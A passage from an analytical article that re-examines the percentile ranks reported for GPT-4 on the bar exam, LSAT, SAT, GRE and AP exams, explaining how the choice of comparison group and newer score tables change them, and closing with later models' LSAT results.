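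According to NCBE data, first-time takers average 143.8 on the MBE. Examiners scale the written half to the MBE, so Martínez used 143.8 for that half too, which gives an average total of 287.6.

The standard deviation, σ, took more work, since no official figure exists for UBE totals. A *z-score* is the number of standard deviations between a score x and the mean μ:

z = (x − μ) / σ, and therefore σ = (x − μ) / z

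If you know the pass mark and the share of people who fail, you know one point on the curve, and with the mean that is enough to calculate σ. Martínez used New York, which has the most candidates of any jurisdiction and a pass mark of 266. His paper doesn't state the pass rate he used or the σ he obtained, but his percentiles fit a σ of about 35, which would correspond to a first-time pass rate of about 73%. With 27% of candidates below 266, z is −0.61, and the calculation is:

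σ = (266 − 287.6) / (−0.61) ≈ 35

GPT-4's z-score is then (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30. About 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile of first-time takers.

To compare GPT-4 with people who qualified as lawyers, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. That takes out 31% of first-time takers, all of whom GPT-4 had beaten. It still beats 62 − 31 = 31 of the remaining 69 in every 100:

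(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 31 / 69 ≈ 45%

The paper gives the percentile as 48 in its abstract and discussion section but as 45 in its results section. In its conversion table, 48 is the percentile for a score of 300, and the correct percentile for 298 is 45.

Martínez repeated the calculation for each half of the exam, using 135 as the cutoff for passing. The table shows his results along with the Illinois percentiles.

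| Comparison group | GPT-4 total (298) | GPT-4 multiple choice (158) | GPT-4 written half (140) | GPT-3.5 total (213) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois takers, February 2019 | ~90th | 95th | 69th | 2nd |
| Illinois takers, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th | 1st |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd | 2nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th | 0 |

OpenAI meant the percentiles in its chart to be conservative, but for the bar exam it used the highest of these four.

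GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam is well above the median in every comparison group, but its written score is above the median only among February test-takers. The total score doesn't show this difference because a strong multiple-choice score makes up for a weaker written one. Human candidates can also pass this way, so the total is the right measure of whether GPT-4 passed, but not of how well it did on either half.

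GPT-3.5's rank also falls, from the reported 10th percentile to the 1st or 2nd, so GPT-4's improvement over it remains very large. The gain is 80 percentile points by OpenAI's figures and 60 by Martínez's figures for first-time takers. Percentile points exaggerate the gap between these two gains, because they are easier to gain near the middle of the distribution, where scores are crowded. In standard deviations, going from the 10th to the 90th percentile is a gain of about 2.6, while going from a score of 213 to 298, with a standard deviation of 35, is a gain of about 2.4. GPT-4 improved about as much as OpenAI's percentiles suggested, but both models ranked lower among human test takers than OpenAI reported.

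Martínez's conversion table can also be used for other scores:

| UBE score | February takers | First-time takers | Gap between February and first-time | July takers | First-time takers who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | 99 | 88 | 11 | 96 | 83 |
| 320 | 98 | 82 | 16 | 90 | 74 |
| 310 | 94 | 74 | 20 | 82 | 62 |
| 300 | 90 | 64 | 26 | 70 | 48 |
| 290 | 85 | 53 | 32 | 59 | 31 |
| 280 | 73 | 41 | 32 | 48 | 15 |
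| 270 | 58 | 31 | 27 | 37 | 0 |
| 260 | 44 | 22 | 22 | 27 | 0 |

The choice of group matters most for middling scores like GPT-4's. The percentiles among February takers and first-time takers differ by 11 points at a score of 330, but by 32 points at 280 and 290. A score of 270, just enough to pass in most places, puts someone ahead of 58% of February takers but none of the people who passed.

### How much the assumptions matter

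The standard deviation of scores, σ, is the least certain number in the calculation. It is estimated from a national average and New York's pass rate, and New York's candidates may be better or worse than the national average. GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers doesn't depend much on σ, because its score of 298 is close to the mean. The table shows GPT-4's percentile for other values of σ, with the mean held at 287.6.

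| σ | Implied first-time pass rate at 266 | GPT-4 among first-time takers | GPT-4 among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 81% | 66th | 55th |
| 31 | 76% | 63rd | 48th |
| 35 | 73% | 62nd | 45th |
| 40 | 71% | 60th | 41st |

The true σ is probably a little below 35. In a normal distribution, half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentile scores is about one standard deviation, and on the July Illinois chart that distance is 31. That chart includes repeaters, whose lower scores should make the spread wider than it is for first-time takers alone.

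The two halves of the exam point the same way. In Martínez's tables, the spread of the total is almost exactly twice the spread of each half, about 35 compared with 17.5. This would be right only if everyone who did well on one half did equally well on the other. If each half has a standard deviation s and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard deviation of the total is:

σ = s × √(2(1 + ρ))

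If s is 17.5 and the correlation is 0.7, which is only a guess, σ is about 32. That would put GPT-4 at about the 63rd percentile of first-time takers and the 47th of those who passed. Martínez took σ from the Illinois chart in an earlier draft, so the 48 in his abstract could be left over from that version. The difference is too small to affect his argument.

An error in the mean would matter more. If first-time takers averaged one point less on each half, GPT-4 would gain about two percentile points. But the mean of 143.8 agrees with the other data. The remaining 23% of July takers scored 16 points lower on average, so the average for everyone in July should be 143.8 − 0.23 × 16 ≈ 140, and a score of 140 was almost exactly the median in July 2018.

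Martínez assumed that scores were normally distributed, partly because official charts of MBE scores look roughly normal. A normal curve also fits the Illinois percentiles for July. With the July median of 282 and a standard deviation of 31, it predicts them to within about three percentile points at every score from 230 to 340. At 298, it predicts the 70th percentile, and the Illinois chart gives about the 68th. The assumption could fail at the extremes of the scale, but GPT-4's score isn't at either extreme.

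To estimate GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers on each half of the exam, Martínez assumed that their scores were as spread out as those of all July takers, including repeaters. If repeaters are 23% of the group and average 16 points lower than first-time takers, removing them should reduce the standard deviation from 17.5 to about 16. GPT-4 would then be at about the 81st percentile on the multiple-choice half instead of the 79th, and the 41st on the written half instead of the 42nd.

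The estimate of GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers assumes that they average about the same on the written half as on the MBE. Scaling makes the two averages about equal for all the candidates in a jurisdiction, but not necessarily for first-time takers. Their lead over repeaters might be smaller in essays than in multiple choice. If it were 12 points instead of 16, their average written score would be about 143 and GPT-4's percentile would rise by two points. Martínez found a small difference in the other direction on the July Illinois chart, where a 145 was at the 61st percentile for multiple choice and the 59th for the written half. The assumption about averages matters far less than the doubts about whether GPT-4's essays deserved a 140.

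The February and July percentiles come from an older Illinois exam that was not quite the UBE. According to Bar Reciprocity's *Illinois Bar Exam*, candidates wrote three essays on Illinois questions and did one practical task, in addition to the six national essays and the MBE. The UBE has no state essays and two practical tasks. Still, the July chart seems to describe recent candidates well. It implies that 67% of July takers scored at least 266, and the pass rate was 68% in the last July exam before Reuters reported on the dispute in 2023. The first-time percentiles don't use the Illinois charts, so the difference between the exams doesn't affect them.

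Martínez's estimates for passers are the weakest because they depend on who counts as having passed. With σ = 35, GPT-4 is at the 45th percentile of people who scored at least 270, but it would be at the 48th with New York's pass mark of 266 and the 51st with a mark of 260. His group also leaves out lawyers who passed on a later attempt. If repeaters average 32 points less on the total, with the same spread, about two thirds of the repeaters who pass score below GPT-4's 298. Adding them in July's proportions would move GPT-4 from the 45th percentile to about the 47th.

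The 15th percentile for the written half is more doubtful. It is too precise and probably too low, although GPT-4's essays are still far below the median. A candidate with 130 on the essays and 150 on the MBE has a total of 280 and passes. But Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the half he was looking at, so the essay comparison leaves this candidate out. He acknowledged that it is implausible to assume all passers score at least 135 on each half, but argued that the errors in the two halves would offset each other. They probably don't in this case. If the halves have a correlation of 0.7 and the cut applies only to the total, GPT-4's essays are at about the 20th percentile of passers, and its multiple-choice score stays at about the 70th.

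Errors in GPT-4's score can change its percentile more than errors in the human distribution. Slightly stricter grading of the written half could lower GPT-4's total by nine points, to 289. GPT-4 would then fall from the 62nd percentile to the 52nd among first-time takers, and from the 45th to about the 30th among passers. Its essays alone would fall to the 31st percentile among July takers and below the 5th among passers.

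The choice of prompt also moves GPT-4's multiple-choice percentile:

| Prompt | MBE score | July takers | First-time takers | Those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 150 | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| Original study | 158 | 86th | 79th | 69th |
| Tailored | 164 | 95th | 87th | 82nd |

The resulting totals of 290 to 304 fall between the 53rd and 68th percentiles of first-time takers. None of these changes brings GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile of that group, which requires a score of about 332.

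### The reply from Katz and Bommarito

Martínez posted the first version of his paper in May 2023. Later that month, Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic. They said law students seem to have learned less during the pandemic, but described the evidence as anecdotal. They agreed with Martínez that the lack of published score distributions makes it difficult to convert scores to percentiles.

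Neither reason addresses the objection that February candidates are unrepresentative. Higher essay marks could make up for the choice of chart only if they were much higher. To reach 320, the 90th percentile on the July chart, GPT-4 would need 162 on the written half instead of 140. Under the study's method of converting marks to points, that requires an average mark of about 4.9 out of 6, and the graders gave it 4.2. Only the evidence essay, one of six, got a mark that high.

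February results give some support to the argument about the pandemic. On the 2019 chart, about 48% of February takers scored at least 266, while only 43% passed in February 2023. GPT-4 might therefore have ranked slightly higher against a more recent February group. But most people take the exam in July, and the Illinois July figures barely changed. The whole July distribution would have to shift down by more than 20 points for GPT-4's score of 298 to be at the 90th percentile.

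Katz and Bommarito also said that they would "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. The journal version by Katz and colleagues, published in April 2024, kept the total of 297. Like the preprint, it gives no percentile for that total in the main text and instead compares GPT-4 with the average test-taker and the pass marks. Those two comparisons hold up well, since GPT-4 beats the average test-taker on the MBE and its total is above every pass mark they list, including the highest at the time, Arizona's 273. The journal version doesn't discuss whether February or July is the better comparison.

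### Which group suits which question

February takers are the right comparison group for estimating how GPT-4 would have ranked in that February's exam. They are a poor choice for almost any other purpose, because most of them have already failed the exam. All July takers, including repeaters, are a better group for ranking GPT-4 among the people at a typical large sitting.

First-time takers are the natural group for comparing GPT-4 with people who have finished law school and prepared for the exam, because each person counts once, even those who fail and retake it. In a talk quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez also preferred this group, but he recommended using those who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. By the first-time estimate, GPT-4 could outperform most law school graduates on the bar exam, as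 the March 2023 story by Sloan claimed in its opening, but not nine in ten of them.

People who pass the bar exam are a reasonable stand-in for newly qualified lawyers, but their scores are a poor measure of how well they could do on it. A candidate gains nothing professionally from scoring 320 instead of 280, as Martínez points out, whereas a higher LSAT score can get an applicant into a better law school. Some passers probably stopped studying when they felt safe. Passers are also recent graduates with the material fresh in their minds, so GPT-4's 45th percentile doesn't show how it would compare with lawyers who have practiced for 20 years. Those lawyers might do worse on the exam and still be much better lawyers.

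Martínez argues that the essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work than the multiple-choice questions are. If so, GPT-4's rank on the written half, roughly the 15th to 20th percentile of passers, is more relevant than its rank on the whole exam to someone deciding whether to use it for legal writing. But the written half is also the part of the score that depends most on the disputed grading.

None of these groups includes the general public. Nearly everyone who takes the bar exam has studied law for years, and most people without that training would presumably fail. GPT-4 could therefore score far above the average adult and still be near the middle of the group that passed. The bar exam percentiles can't be used to measure the gap between GPT-4 and the average adult.

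## Who takes the LSAT, SAT, GRE and AP exams, and how their percentiles change

The LSAT, SAT, GRE and AP exams all have official percentile tables or score distributions, so ranking GPT-4 among their test-takers is easier than it was for the bar exam. But each exam's organizers choose whose scores to count, and they keep updating the figures. GPT-4's scores are the same as in March 2023, but because the human comparison groups have changed, its GRE Quantitative percentile has dropped from the 80th to the 60th on the newest tables and its LSAT percentile from the 88th to the 80th. Its SAT percentiles have barely moved.

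| Exam | Whose results count | Period in the newest table | People who take it more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | everyone who took it | testing years 2023–24 to 2025–26 | count once per test |
| SAT, user percentile | high-school graduates who took it | last three graduating classes | seem to count once |
| SAT, national percentile | a sample representing all US students in 11th and 12th grade | a research study | not relevant |
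| GRE | everyone who took it, in any country | July 2021 to June 2024 | probably count each time |
| AP | everyone who took that subject's exam | 2026 | count once per year |

### The two SAT percentiles

The College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT and the AP program, publishes two percentiles for every SAT score. *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* lists both. The *user percentile* ranks a score among students who took the SAT and graduated from high school in the past three school years. The *nationally representative percentile* ranks it among all US students in the last two years of high school, including those who wouldn't normally take the test. This percentile comes from a research study whose results are weighted to represent the whole student population.

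The user group consists of students in a graduating class, so someone who took the SAT three times should count once, though the College Board doesn't specify which score it uses.

OpenAI didn't specify which percentile it used either, but its figures for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 give the answer:

| Section and score | Reported by OpenAI | Current user percentile | Current national percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
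| Reading and Writing, 710 (GPT-4) | ~93rd | 94th | 97th |
| Reading and Writing, 670 (GPT-3.5) | ~87th | 88th | 93rd |
| Math, 700 (GPT-4) | ~89th | 91st | 95th |
| Math, 590 (GPT-3.5) | ~70th | 73rd | 79th |

OpenAI's four figures are within three points of the user percentiles and four to nine points below the national ones. OpenAI must have used the user percentiles, unless the national table has changed far more than the user table.

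Even the small remaining differences may not be real changes. The College Board defines a percentile as the percentage of students with an equal or lower score, while LSAC and ETS count only lower scores. The share of students who scored below 700 in math is therefore in the row for 690, which gives 90%. Reading the other three scores the same way puts all four results within one point of OpenAI's figures.

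This stability is a little surprising because the SAT itself has changed. GPT-4 took the paper version, which had separate math portions with and without a calculator, according to the College Board's *SAT Understanding Scores*. The College Board has since replaced it with a shorter digital test that uses the same 200 to 800 scale. Neither the new format nor three new graduating classes changed the percentile rank of a 700 much.

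The uncertainty in a single SAT score is larger than any of these changes. According to the same College Board leaflet, a student's section score would typically vary by about 30 points either way if they took the test again. For a 700 in math, that means 670 to 730, or the 87th to the 94th user percentile.

The national percentile helps to test Aschenbrenner's claim that GPT-4 was ahead of the vast majority of high-school students, which the AP results couldn't settle. It covers only people still in school, in the two oldest grades. GPT-4's SAT scores equal or beat those of about 97% of these students in reading and writing and 95% in math. Aschenbrenner was right about the SAT, and OpenAI's figures slightly understate GPT-4's standing among these students.

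Even a gap of a few points between the two percentiles matters near the top of a distribution. In math, 9% of SAT users score above 700, compared with 5% of students nationally, so switching from users to the national group cuts the share of people ahead of GPT-4 by almost half. The choice of group hardly matters in the middle, where a total score of 1010 out of 1600 is at the 48th percentile of users and the 50th nationally. At lower scores the order reverses, and a total of 800 is at the 17th percentile of users and the 14th nationally.

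Students who take the SAT therefore don't score much higher on average than other students, but their scores are more spread out. One likely reason is that many states give the SAT to all their students during the school day, including many who don't plan to go to college. The national figures also come from a study rather than from real exam results, which might make them less accurate for very high and very low scores.

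### Why GPT-4's GRE Quantitative rank fell

ETS gives the GRE in more than 160 countries and lets people take it at home, according to its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025). Its percentile tables include test-takers from all of these countries over a three-year period. ETS warns that percentile ranks may change as the period moves forward, and it tells admissions staff to use the most recent table when they compare applicants.

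OpenAI didn't use the most recent table. For the GRE percentiles, it cited a page by the test-prep company Magoosh, dated April 2021, almost two years before GPT-4's release. That probably made little difference at the time. *What are GRE Score Percentiles And What Do They Mean*, on another prep site, has a chart labeled 2022 that puts a quantitative score of 163 at the 79th percentile, one point below OpenAI's figure. The official table in force in March 2023 may have put it a few points lower still, because the percentile rank of a 163 was already falling.

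The longer record comes from a series of ETS tables, including *GRE General Test Interpretive Data* for 2014 to 2017 and its 2024 and 2025 editions. The first row comes from a university's copy of an older ETS table.

| Period | Quantitative score of 163 | Verbal score of 163 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2012 to June 2015 | 85th | 92nd |
| July 2014 to June 2017 | 83rd | 93rd |
| Chart labeled 2022 | 79th | 92nd |
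| July 2020 to June 2023 | 63rd | 91st |
| July 2021 to June 2024 | 60th | 91st |

(Anyone who checks the newest table should know that its heading still has the previous period's dates. The footnote has the right ones.)

For over a decade, the percentile for a GRE score of 163 has stayed within two points on the verbal measure but has fallen 25 points on the quantitative measure. The quantitative percentile fell because a larger share of test takers now scores 163 or higher. Easier questions aren't the cause if equating works as intended, and ETS says that a given score represents about the same level of ability whenever someone earned it. ETS set the average at 150 for both measures when it introduced the current scale in 2011. In the newest table, the quantitative average is 157.6 and the median is about 160.

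The main reason seems to be that fewer Americans take the GRE and more Indians do. TOEFL Resources, a blog about language and admissions tests, collected the yearly totals from ETS reports. People took the test 532,826 times in 2018–19 and only 256,215 times in 2023–24, a fall of about half. Three education sites give ETS's figures by citizenship:

| Year | US | India | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
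| 2020–21 | 180,294 | 70,136 | 60,081 | Yocket |
| 2021–22 | 124,151 | 114,647 | not given | Careers360 |
| 2022–23 | 97,676 | 113,304 | 57,769 | Y-Axis |

These figures, combined with the totals from TOEFL Resources, imply that the share of test-takers who were American fell from 49% to 31% in two years, while the combined share of Indian and Chinese citizens rose from 36% to 54%.

Test-takers from India and China do well on the quantitative sections of the GRE. Indian citizens averaged 160.3 in 2020–21, according to Yocket, a study-abroad company. Chinese test-takers averaged 163.4 in 2012–13, according to a table of country averages published by Inside Higher Ed. GPT-4 scored 163, which OpenAI put at the 80th percentile, but that score would have been roughly average among people who took the GRE in China.

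Changes in nationality probably don't explain the whole drop. India's quantitative average was 154.3 in the 2012–13 table, six points lower than in 2020–21, so Indian test-takers have become stronger or better prepared as well as more numerous. Also, as more graduate programs stop requiring the GRE, the Americans who still take it may be applying disproportionately to technical programs that require a quantitative score.

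GPT-4's writing score supports this explanation because its percentile has risen while that of its quantitative score has fallen. OpenAI put a writing score of 4 at the 54th percentile, and the newest ETS table puts it at the 63rd. Indian test-takers averaged 3.0 in writing in 2020–21, below the overall average of 3.4 in the newest table. A larger share of Indian test-takers should therefore lower the percentile of a given quantitative score and raise that of a given writing score.

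The change in the GRE's format came too late to be the main cause of the fall in quantitative percentiles. On 22 September 2023, ETS cut the verbal and quantitative measures from 40 scored questions each to 27 and dropped one of the two essays, according to its guide. But a quantitative 163 had already fallen to the 63rd percentile in the table covering scores through June 2023, before anyone had taken the shorter test. Cheating on the at-home version is another possible cause, but there are few known cases. TOEFL Resources cites a report that business schools overturned dozens of acceptances over it, whereas the newest table covers 930,062 quantitative scores.

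That total probably counts people again if they retake the GRE in a later year. ETS says the table covers all "individuals who tested", which sounds as if each person counts once. However, the three yearly totals add up to 341,574 + 319,101 + 256,215 = 916,890, slightly less than the number in the table. If ETS counted each person once over the whole period, its number should be smaller than the sum.

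The newest table has three consequences for GPT-4:

- The text-only version of GPT-4 scored 157 on the quantitative measure. OpenAI put this at the 62nd percentile, but it is now at the 42nd, so whether this version beats the median test-taker depends on the year of the table.
- Errors in the score matter more than they used to. Scores from 161 to 165 ran from the 74th to the 84th percentile on the 2022 chart and now run from the 53rd to the 67th. OpenAI's doubtful formula for converting GRE scores could easily be off by two points.
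- A perfect quantitative score of 170 is now only at the 91st percentile, because 9% of test-takers get one. It was at the 97th in the table for 2012 to 2015. No model can now do better than the 91st percentile on this measure, however good it is at math.

The percentile for a 163 may not keep falling. The number of GRE tests taken in India fell from 110,512 in 2022–23 to 59,113 in 2023–24, according to TOEFL Resources. If the number stays low, later percentile tables will include fewer Indian test-takers, and the percentile for a 163 could rise again.

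ETS's *Score Interpretation Resources* page also has percentile tables for people who plan to get an MBA and score distributions for about 300 intended fields of graduate study. A 163 presumably ranks much lower among future physicists than among future historians. The field distributions would be more useful than the general table for comparing GPT-4 with applicants in a particular field, though OpenAI had no reason to choose any one field.

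### The LSAT and the end of logic games

OpenAI put GPT-4's LSAT score of 163 at about the 88th percentile but, as with the bar exam, listed no source for that percentile in its references.

In LSAC's newest table, which covers the testing years 2023–24 to 2025–26, a score of 163 is at the 80.05th percentile. The 161 that GPT-4 scored without images is at the 74th percentile instead of the reported 83rd, and GPT-3.5's 149 is at the 33rd instead of the 40th. A candidate now needs a 166 to reach about the 88th percentile.

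Some of this difference probably existed already when OpenAI published its report in March 2023. The 2022–23 testing year was still under way, so the latest complete three-year period was 2019 to 2022. Figures from the table for that period are not available here, but a slightly later table is informative.

Leland's *LSAT Percentiles Explained (2025)* quotes the table for 2021 to 2024, which puts a 160 at the 75th percentile. In the newest table, a 163 ranks nine percentile points above a 160. If the spacing was similar in the earlier table, a 163 was at about the 84th percentile in 2021 to 2024. OpenAI put a 163 at the 88th percentile, which would imply a fall of four points between two periods that share a testing year. A fall that fast is possible, but OpenAI may have used an older table.

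Since then the decline has been gradual. A 160 fell from the 75th percentile in the 2021–2024 table to the 71st in the newest. According to Num8ers' *2026–2027 LSAT Score Guide*, a 165 fell from 86.50 to 85.17 in the latest yearly update. Near 160, one LSAT point is worth about three percentile points, so an improvement of a little over one LSAT point among candidates would be enough to produce the whole four-percentile drop at 160. That is compatible with LSAC's description of the score distributions as very similar.

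The most obvious explanation for the shift in LSAT percentiles is a change in the test's format. In August 2024, LSAC replaced the logic games, a section of puzzles in which candidates worked out, for example, who could sit next to whom under a set of rules, with a second section of short arguments. The 2021–2024 table contains only tests with logic games, while two of the three years in the newest table come after their removal.

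It doesn't prove much, though. Because LSAC equates the scores, the new format shouldn't raise them by itself, but it could have attracted people who had avoided the LSAT because of the games. Test volumes also rose every year after 2021–22 and reached an all-time high in 2024–25, according to LSAC. If more of those tests were retakes by people who had practiced since their last attempt, scores would rise, because the table counts every test. And if the estimate of the 84th percentile is about right, half of the gap between 88 and 80 existed before the logic games were removed, so their removal can explain at most the other half.

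GPT-4 scored 163 on the old LSAT, which included logic games. A 163 is now at the 80th percentile, but GPT-4 might not get that score on the current test, which has no logic games. Equating relies on how people perform on the two formats, and a model that is unusually good or bad at logic games could score differently on the new one.

The scores law schools consider are distributed differently from those in LSAC's table, because many applicants take the LSAT more than once and schools usually care about the best result. LSD.Law's *LSAT score for applicants* ranks scores against applicants' highest scores. Keeping only each person's best score removes many of the lower ones, so a 163 almost certainly has a lower percentile among applicants than among all tests taken.

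### How AP marks become percentile bands

An AP exam has only five possible marks. A 5 means that the student is extremely well qualified to get college credit for the course, a 3 means qualified, and a 1 carries no recommendation. The College Board publishes the share of students who got each mark, which is enough to work out a band of percentiles:

lower end = share of students with a lower mark

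upper end = share of students with the same mark or a lower one

GPT-4 got a 4 on AP Physics 2, which OpenAI reported as the 66th to 84th percentile. OpenAI must have calculated this range from the share of students who got each score. In College Board's *AP Physics 2 Student Score Distributions* (2022), 6.3% of 17,842 students got a 1, 24.1% got a 2, 35.3% got a 3, 18.1% got a 4 and 16.3% got a 5. The share who scored below 4 is 6.3 + 24.1 + 35.3 = 65.7%, and adding the students who got a 4 gives 83.8%.

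OpenAI's chart shows only the lower end of each percentile band. This is conservative for a single score, such as GPT-4's 5 in AP Biology, shown as the 85th percentile, but it can overstate the difference between two models. In AP Chemistry, GPT-3.5 got a 2 (22nd–46th percentile) and GPT-4 got a 4 (71st–88th), so the chart shows a gain of 49 points. The real gain could be as small as 25 points, if GPT-3.5 was at the top of its band and GPT-4 at the bottom, or as large as 66, if the reverse was true.

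### Why a 4 in calculus ranks lower than a 4 in chemistry

GPT-4 also got a 4 in AP Calculus BC, but there a 4 covers only the 43rd to 59th percentiles because so many students do better. In 2022, 41% of Calculus BC students got a 5, compared with 12% in Chemistry.

Students choose which AP exams to take, and Calculus BC mostly attracts people who are good at math. It covers more material than Calculus AB, the other AP calculus course. In College Board's *2026 AP Score Distributions* (2026), 46% of BC students got a 5, compared with 20% of AB students. A 4 covers the 32nd to 54th percentiles in BC and the 52nd to 80th in AB. A 4 is meant to show similar readiness for college credit in every subject, so most of this difference presumably comes from which students take each exam.

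Language exams show the effect of selection even more clearly. In 2026, 48% of students got a 5 in AP Chinese, so the top mark begins at the 52nd percentile. Some of these students speak Chinese at home. For the language exams, College Board's *Student Score Distributions* (2025) defines a separate category of "standard" students, who generally learned the language in US schools.

GPT-4 earned the same mark in Calculus BC and chemistry, but its percentile band was lower in calculus because it was compared with stronger students. The lower band is therefore not evidence that it was worse at math than at chemistry. Its SAT Math score, at about the 89th percentile of a much broader group of students, is consistent with this.

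The AP reference population also mixes ages. Eleventh graders took 2.4 million of the 6.2 million AP exams in 2025, and 75% of their scores were 3 or higher, compared with 68% for twelfth graders, according to College Board's *AP Score Distributions for Specific Student Grade-Level Groups* (2025). Older students don't necessarily do better, because the two groups choose different subjects and differ in other ways.

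### How AP marks have become more generous

The percentile bands for AP scores change from year to year, and in Calculus BC the band for a 4 has moved down. The 2021 and 2025 figures come from those years' editions of College Board's *AP Calculus BC Student Score Distributions*, and the 2022 figures follow from OpenAI's bands.

| Year | Students with a 5 | Students with a 4 | Band for a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
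| 2021 | 38% | 17% | 45th–62nd |
| 2022 | 41% | 16% | 43rd–59th |
| 2025 | 44% | 22% | 34th–56th |
| 2026 | 46% | 22% | 32nd–54th |

The change in Chemistry is larger. In 2026, 6% of students got a 1, 18% got a 2 and 30% got a 3, so a 4 begins at the 54th percentile, 17 points lower than in 2022. The top of the band for a 4 fell only from the 88th percentile to the 85th. That band is much wider because 31% of students now get a 4, up from 17%. Biology's band for a 5 hasn't moved, since 15% of students got a 5 in both years.

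The higher marks in these subjects are part of a general rise. Across all AP exams, the share of 4s rose from 20.6% in 2022 to 27.4% in 2025, and the share of 5s rose from 15.1% to 18.0%, according to College Board's *AP Score Distributions* (2025). The share of 1s fell from 19.0% to 10.5%. Meanwhile, the number of exams grew by about 30%, from 4.8 million to 6.2 million. Such fast growth would normally bring in weaker students and lower the average mark, so better students probably don't fully explain the rise.

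The College Board has also changed how it sets the thresholds for each AP score. It used to rely on small panels of educators, but it has been moving subjects to *evidence-based standard setting*, which makes more use of data on student performance. Legacy Online School's *AP Environmental Science* partly credits the new method for the rise in that subject's pass rate (the share of students scoring 3 or higher) from 54.1% in 2024 to 69.2% in 2025. Students rarely improve that much in a year, so most of the rise probably came from the change in thresholds.

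This makes an old AP mark harder to update than an old GRE or LSAT score. ETS and LSAC try to make each scaled score represent the same level of performance over time, so GPT-4's LSAT score of 163 can reasonably be looked up in a new percentile table. But if the College Board lowers the threshold for a 4, a 4 in 2026 represents weaker work than a 4 in 2022, and GPT-4's old answers might now earn a higher mark.

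For example, a 2 on AP English Language covered the 14th to 44th percentiles in 2022. In 2026, it covers only the 10th to 25th, and a 3 covers the 25th to 57th. Suppose the students of 2026 are as good as those of 2022, and only the thresholds have changed. Then everyone between the 25th and 44th percentiles, who got a 2 in 2022, would now get a 3. That is 19 of the 30 percentile points in the old band, or nearly two thirds of its students. GPT-4 was somewhere in the old band, so its failing score in English could well be a pass by current standards, with no change in its rank among students.

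The same applies to Chemistry. If students now are as good as earlier ones, GPT-4's answers still rank between the 71st and 88th percentiles and would probably earn a 4 again, or possibly a 5. The weakest student who now gets a 4 is at the 54th percentile, the new lower end of the range, and GPT-4 did better than that.

### GPT-4's percentiles on the newest tables

The last column of the table below gives the current rank of each score or mark. For the AP exams, this is the rank of the mark and not necessarily of GPT-4's answers, for the reason just given. In eight of the nine subjects where GPT-4 got a 5, the lower end of the mark's percentile range moved by four points or less. The exception was US Government, where the share of 5s rose from 12% to 23%. In the four subjects where GPT-4 got a 4, the lower end fell by 11 to 17 points.

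| Exam | GPT-4 score | Percentile as reported | Percentile on the newest official table |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 163 | ~88th | 80th |
| SAT Reading and Writing | 710 | ~93rd | 94th of users, 97th nationally |
| SAT Math | 700 | ~89th | 91st of users, 95th nationally |
| GRE Quantitative | 163 | ~80th | 60th |
| GRE Verbal | 169 | ~99th | 99th |
| GRE Writing | 4 | ~54th | 63rd |
| AP Art History | 5 | 86th–100th | 85th–100th |
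| AP Biology | 5 | 85th–100th | 85th–100th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 | 43rd–59th | 32nd–54th |
| AP Chemistry | 4 | 71st–88th | 54th–85th |
| AP English Language | 2 | 14th–44th | 10th–25th |
| AP English Literature | 2 | 8th–22nd | 11th–27th |
| AP Environmental Science | 5 | 91st–100th | 87th–100th |
| AP Macroeconomics | 5 | 84th–100th | 81st–100th |
| AP Microeconomics | 5 | 82nd–100th | 81st–100th |
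| AP Physics 2 | 4 | 66th–84th | 51st–80th |
| AP Psychology | 5 | 83rd–100th | 85th–100th |
| AP Statistics | 5 | 85th–100th | 83rd–100th |
| AP US Government | 5 | 88th–100th | 77th–100th |
| AP US History | 5 | 89th–100th | 86th–100th |
| AP World History | 4 | 65th–87th | 50th–86th |

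## What later models have scored

AI developers kept publishing exam results after GPT-4, but less often as percentiles. When Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, it reported that the model scored above the 90th percentile on the reading and writing parts of the GRE. For the bar exam, it reported only that the model answered 76.5% of the questions correctly on the multiple-choice half. In March 2024, it reported that Claude 3 Opus scored 161 on the LSAT and answered 85% of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions correctly. Also in 2024, Meta and OpenAI reported exam results for Llama 3 and o1, mostly as the share of questions answered correctly.

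Accuracy is harder to compare with human performance, because readers have to find both the score conversion and the distribution of human scores themselves. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of large models, also includes the multiple-choice half of the bar exam (MBE) among its tests, and measures accuracy on 608 questions from NCBE. A real exam has 200 questions, so the 608 presumably come from several exams, and no single conversion chart would fit them all.

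### Perfect scores on the LSAT

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight *reasoning models*, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The main test was the April 2025 LSAT, which has 50 questions on logical reasoning and 27 on reading comprehension. The training data of all eight models ended before that month, so none should have seen the questions. Ku also used 1,037 questions from ten older practice tests. The models may have seen those in training, but a larger set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy. Neither set includes logic games, which were part of the LSAT that GPT-4 took.

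Ku sent the model each question in a separate request, even when several questions shared a reading passage, and tried three prompts. The minimal prompt asked for the answer. The expert prompt told the model to act as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and to give a reason for eliminating each wrong choice. The letter-only prompt asked for only a single letter, though the models could still reason before giving it.

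| Model | Errors out of 77, minimal prompt | Errors, expert prompt | Errors, letter-only prompt | Accuracy on 1,037 older questions, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0 | 1 | 3 | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 97.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 97.9% |
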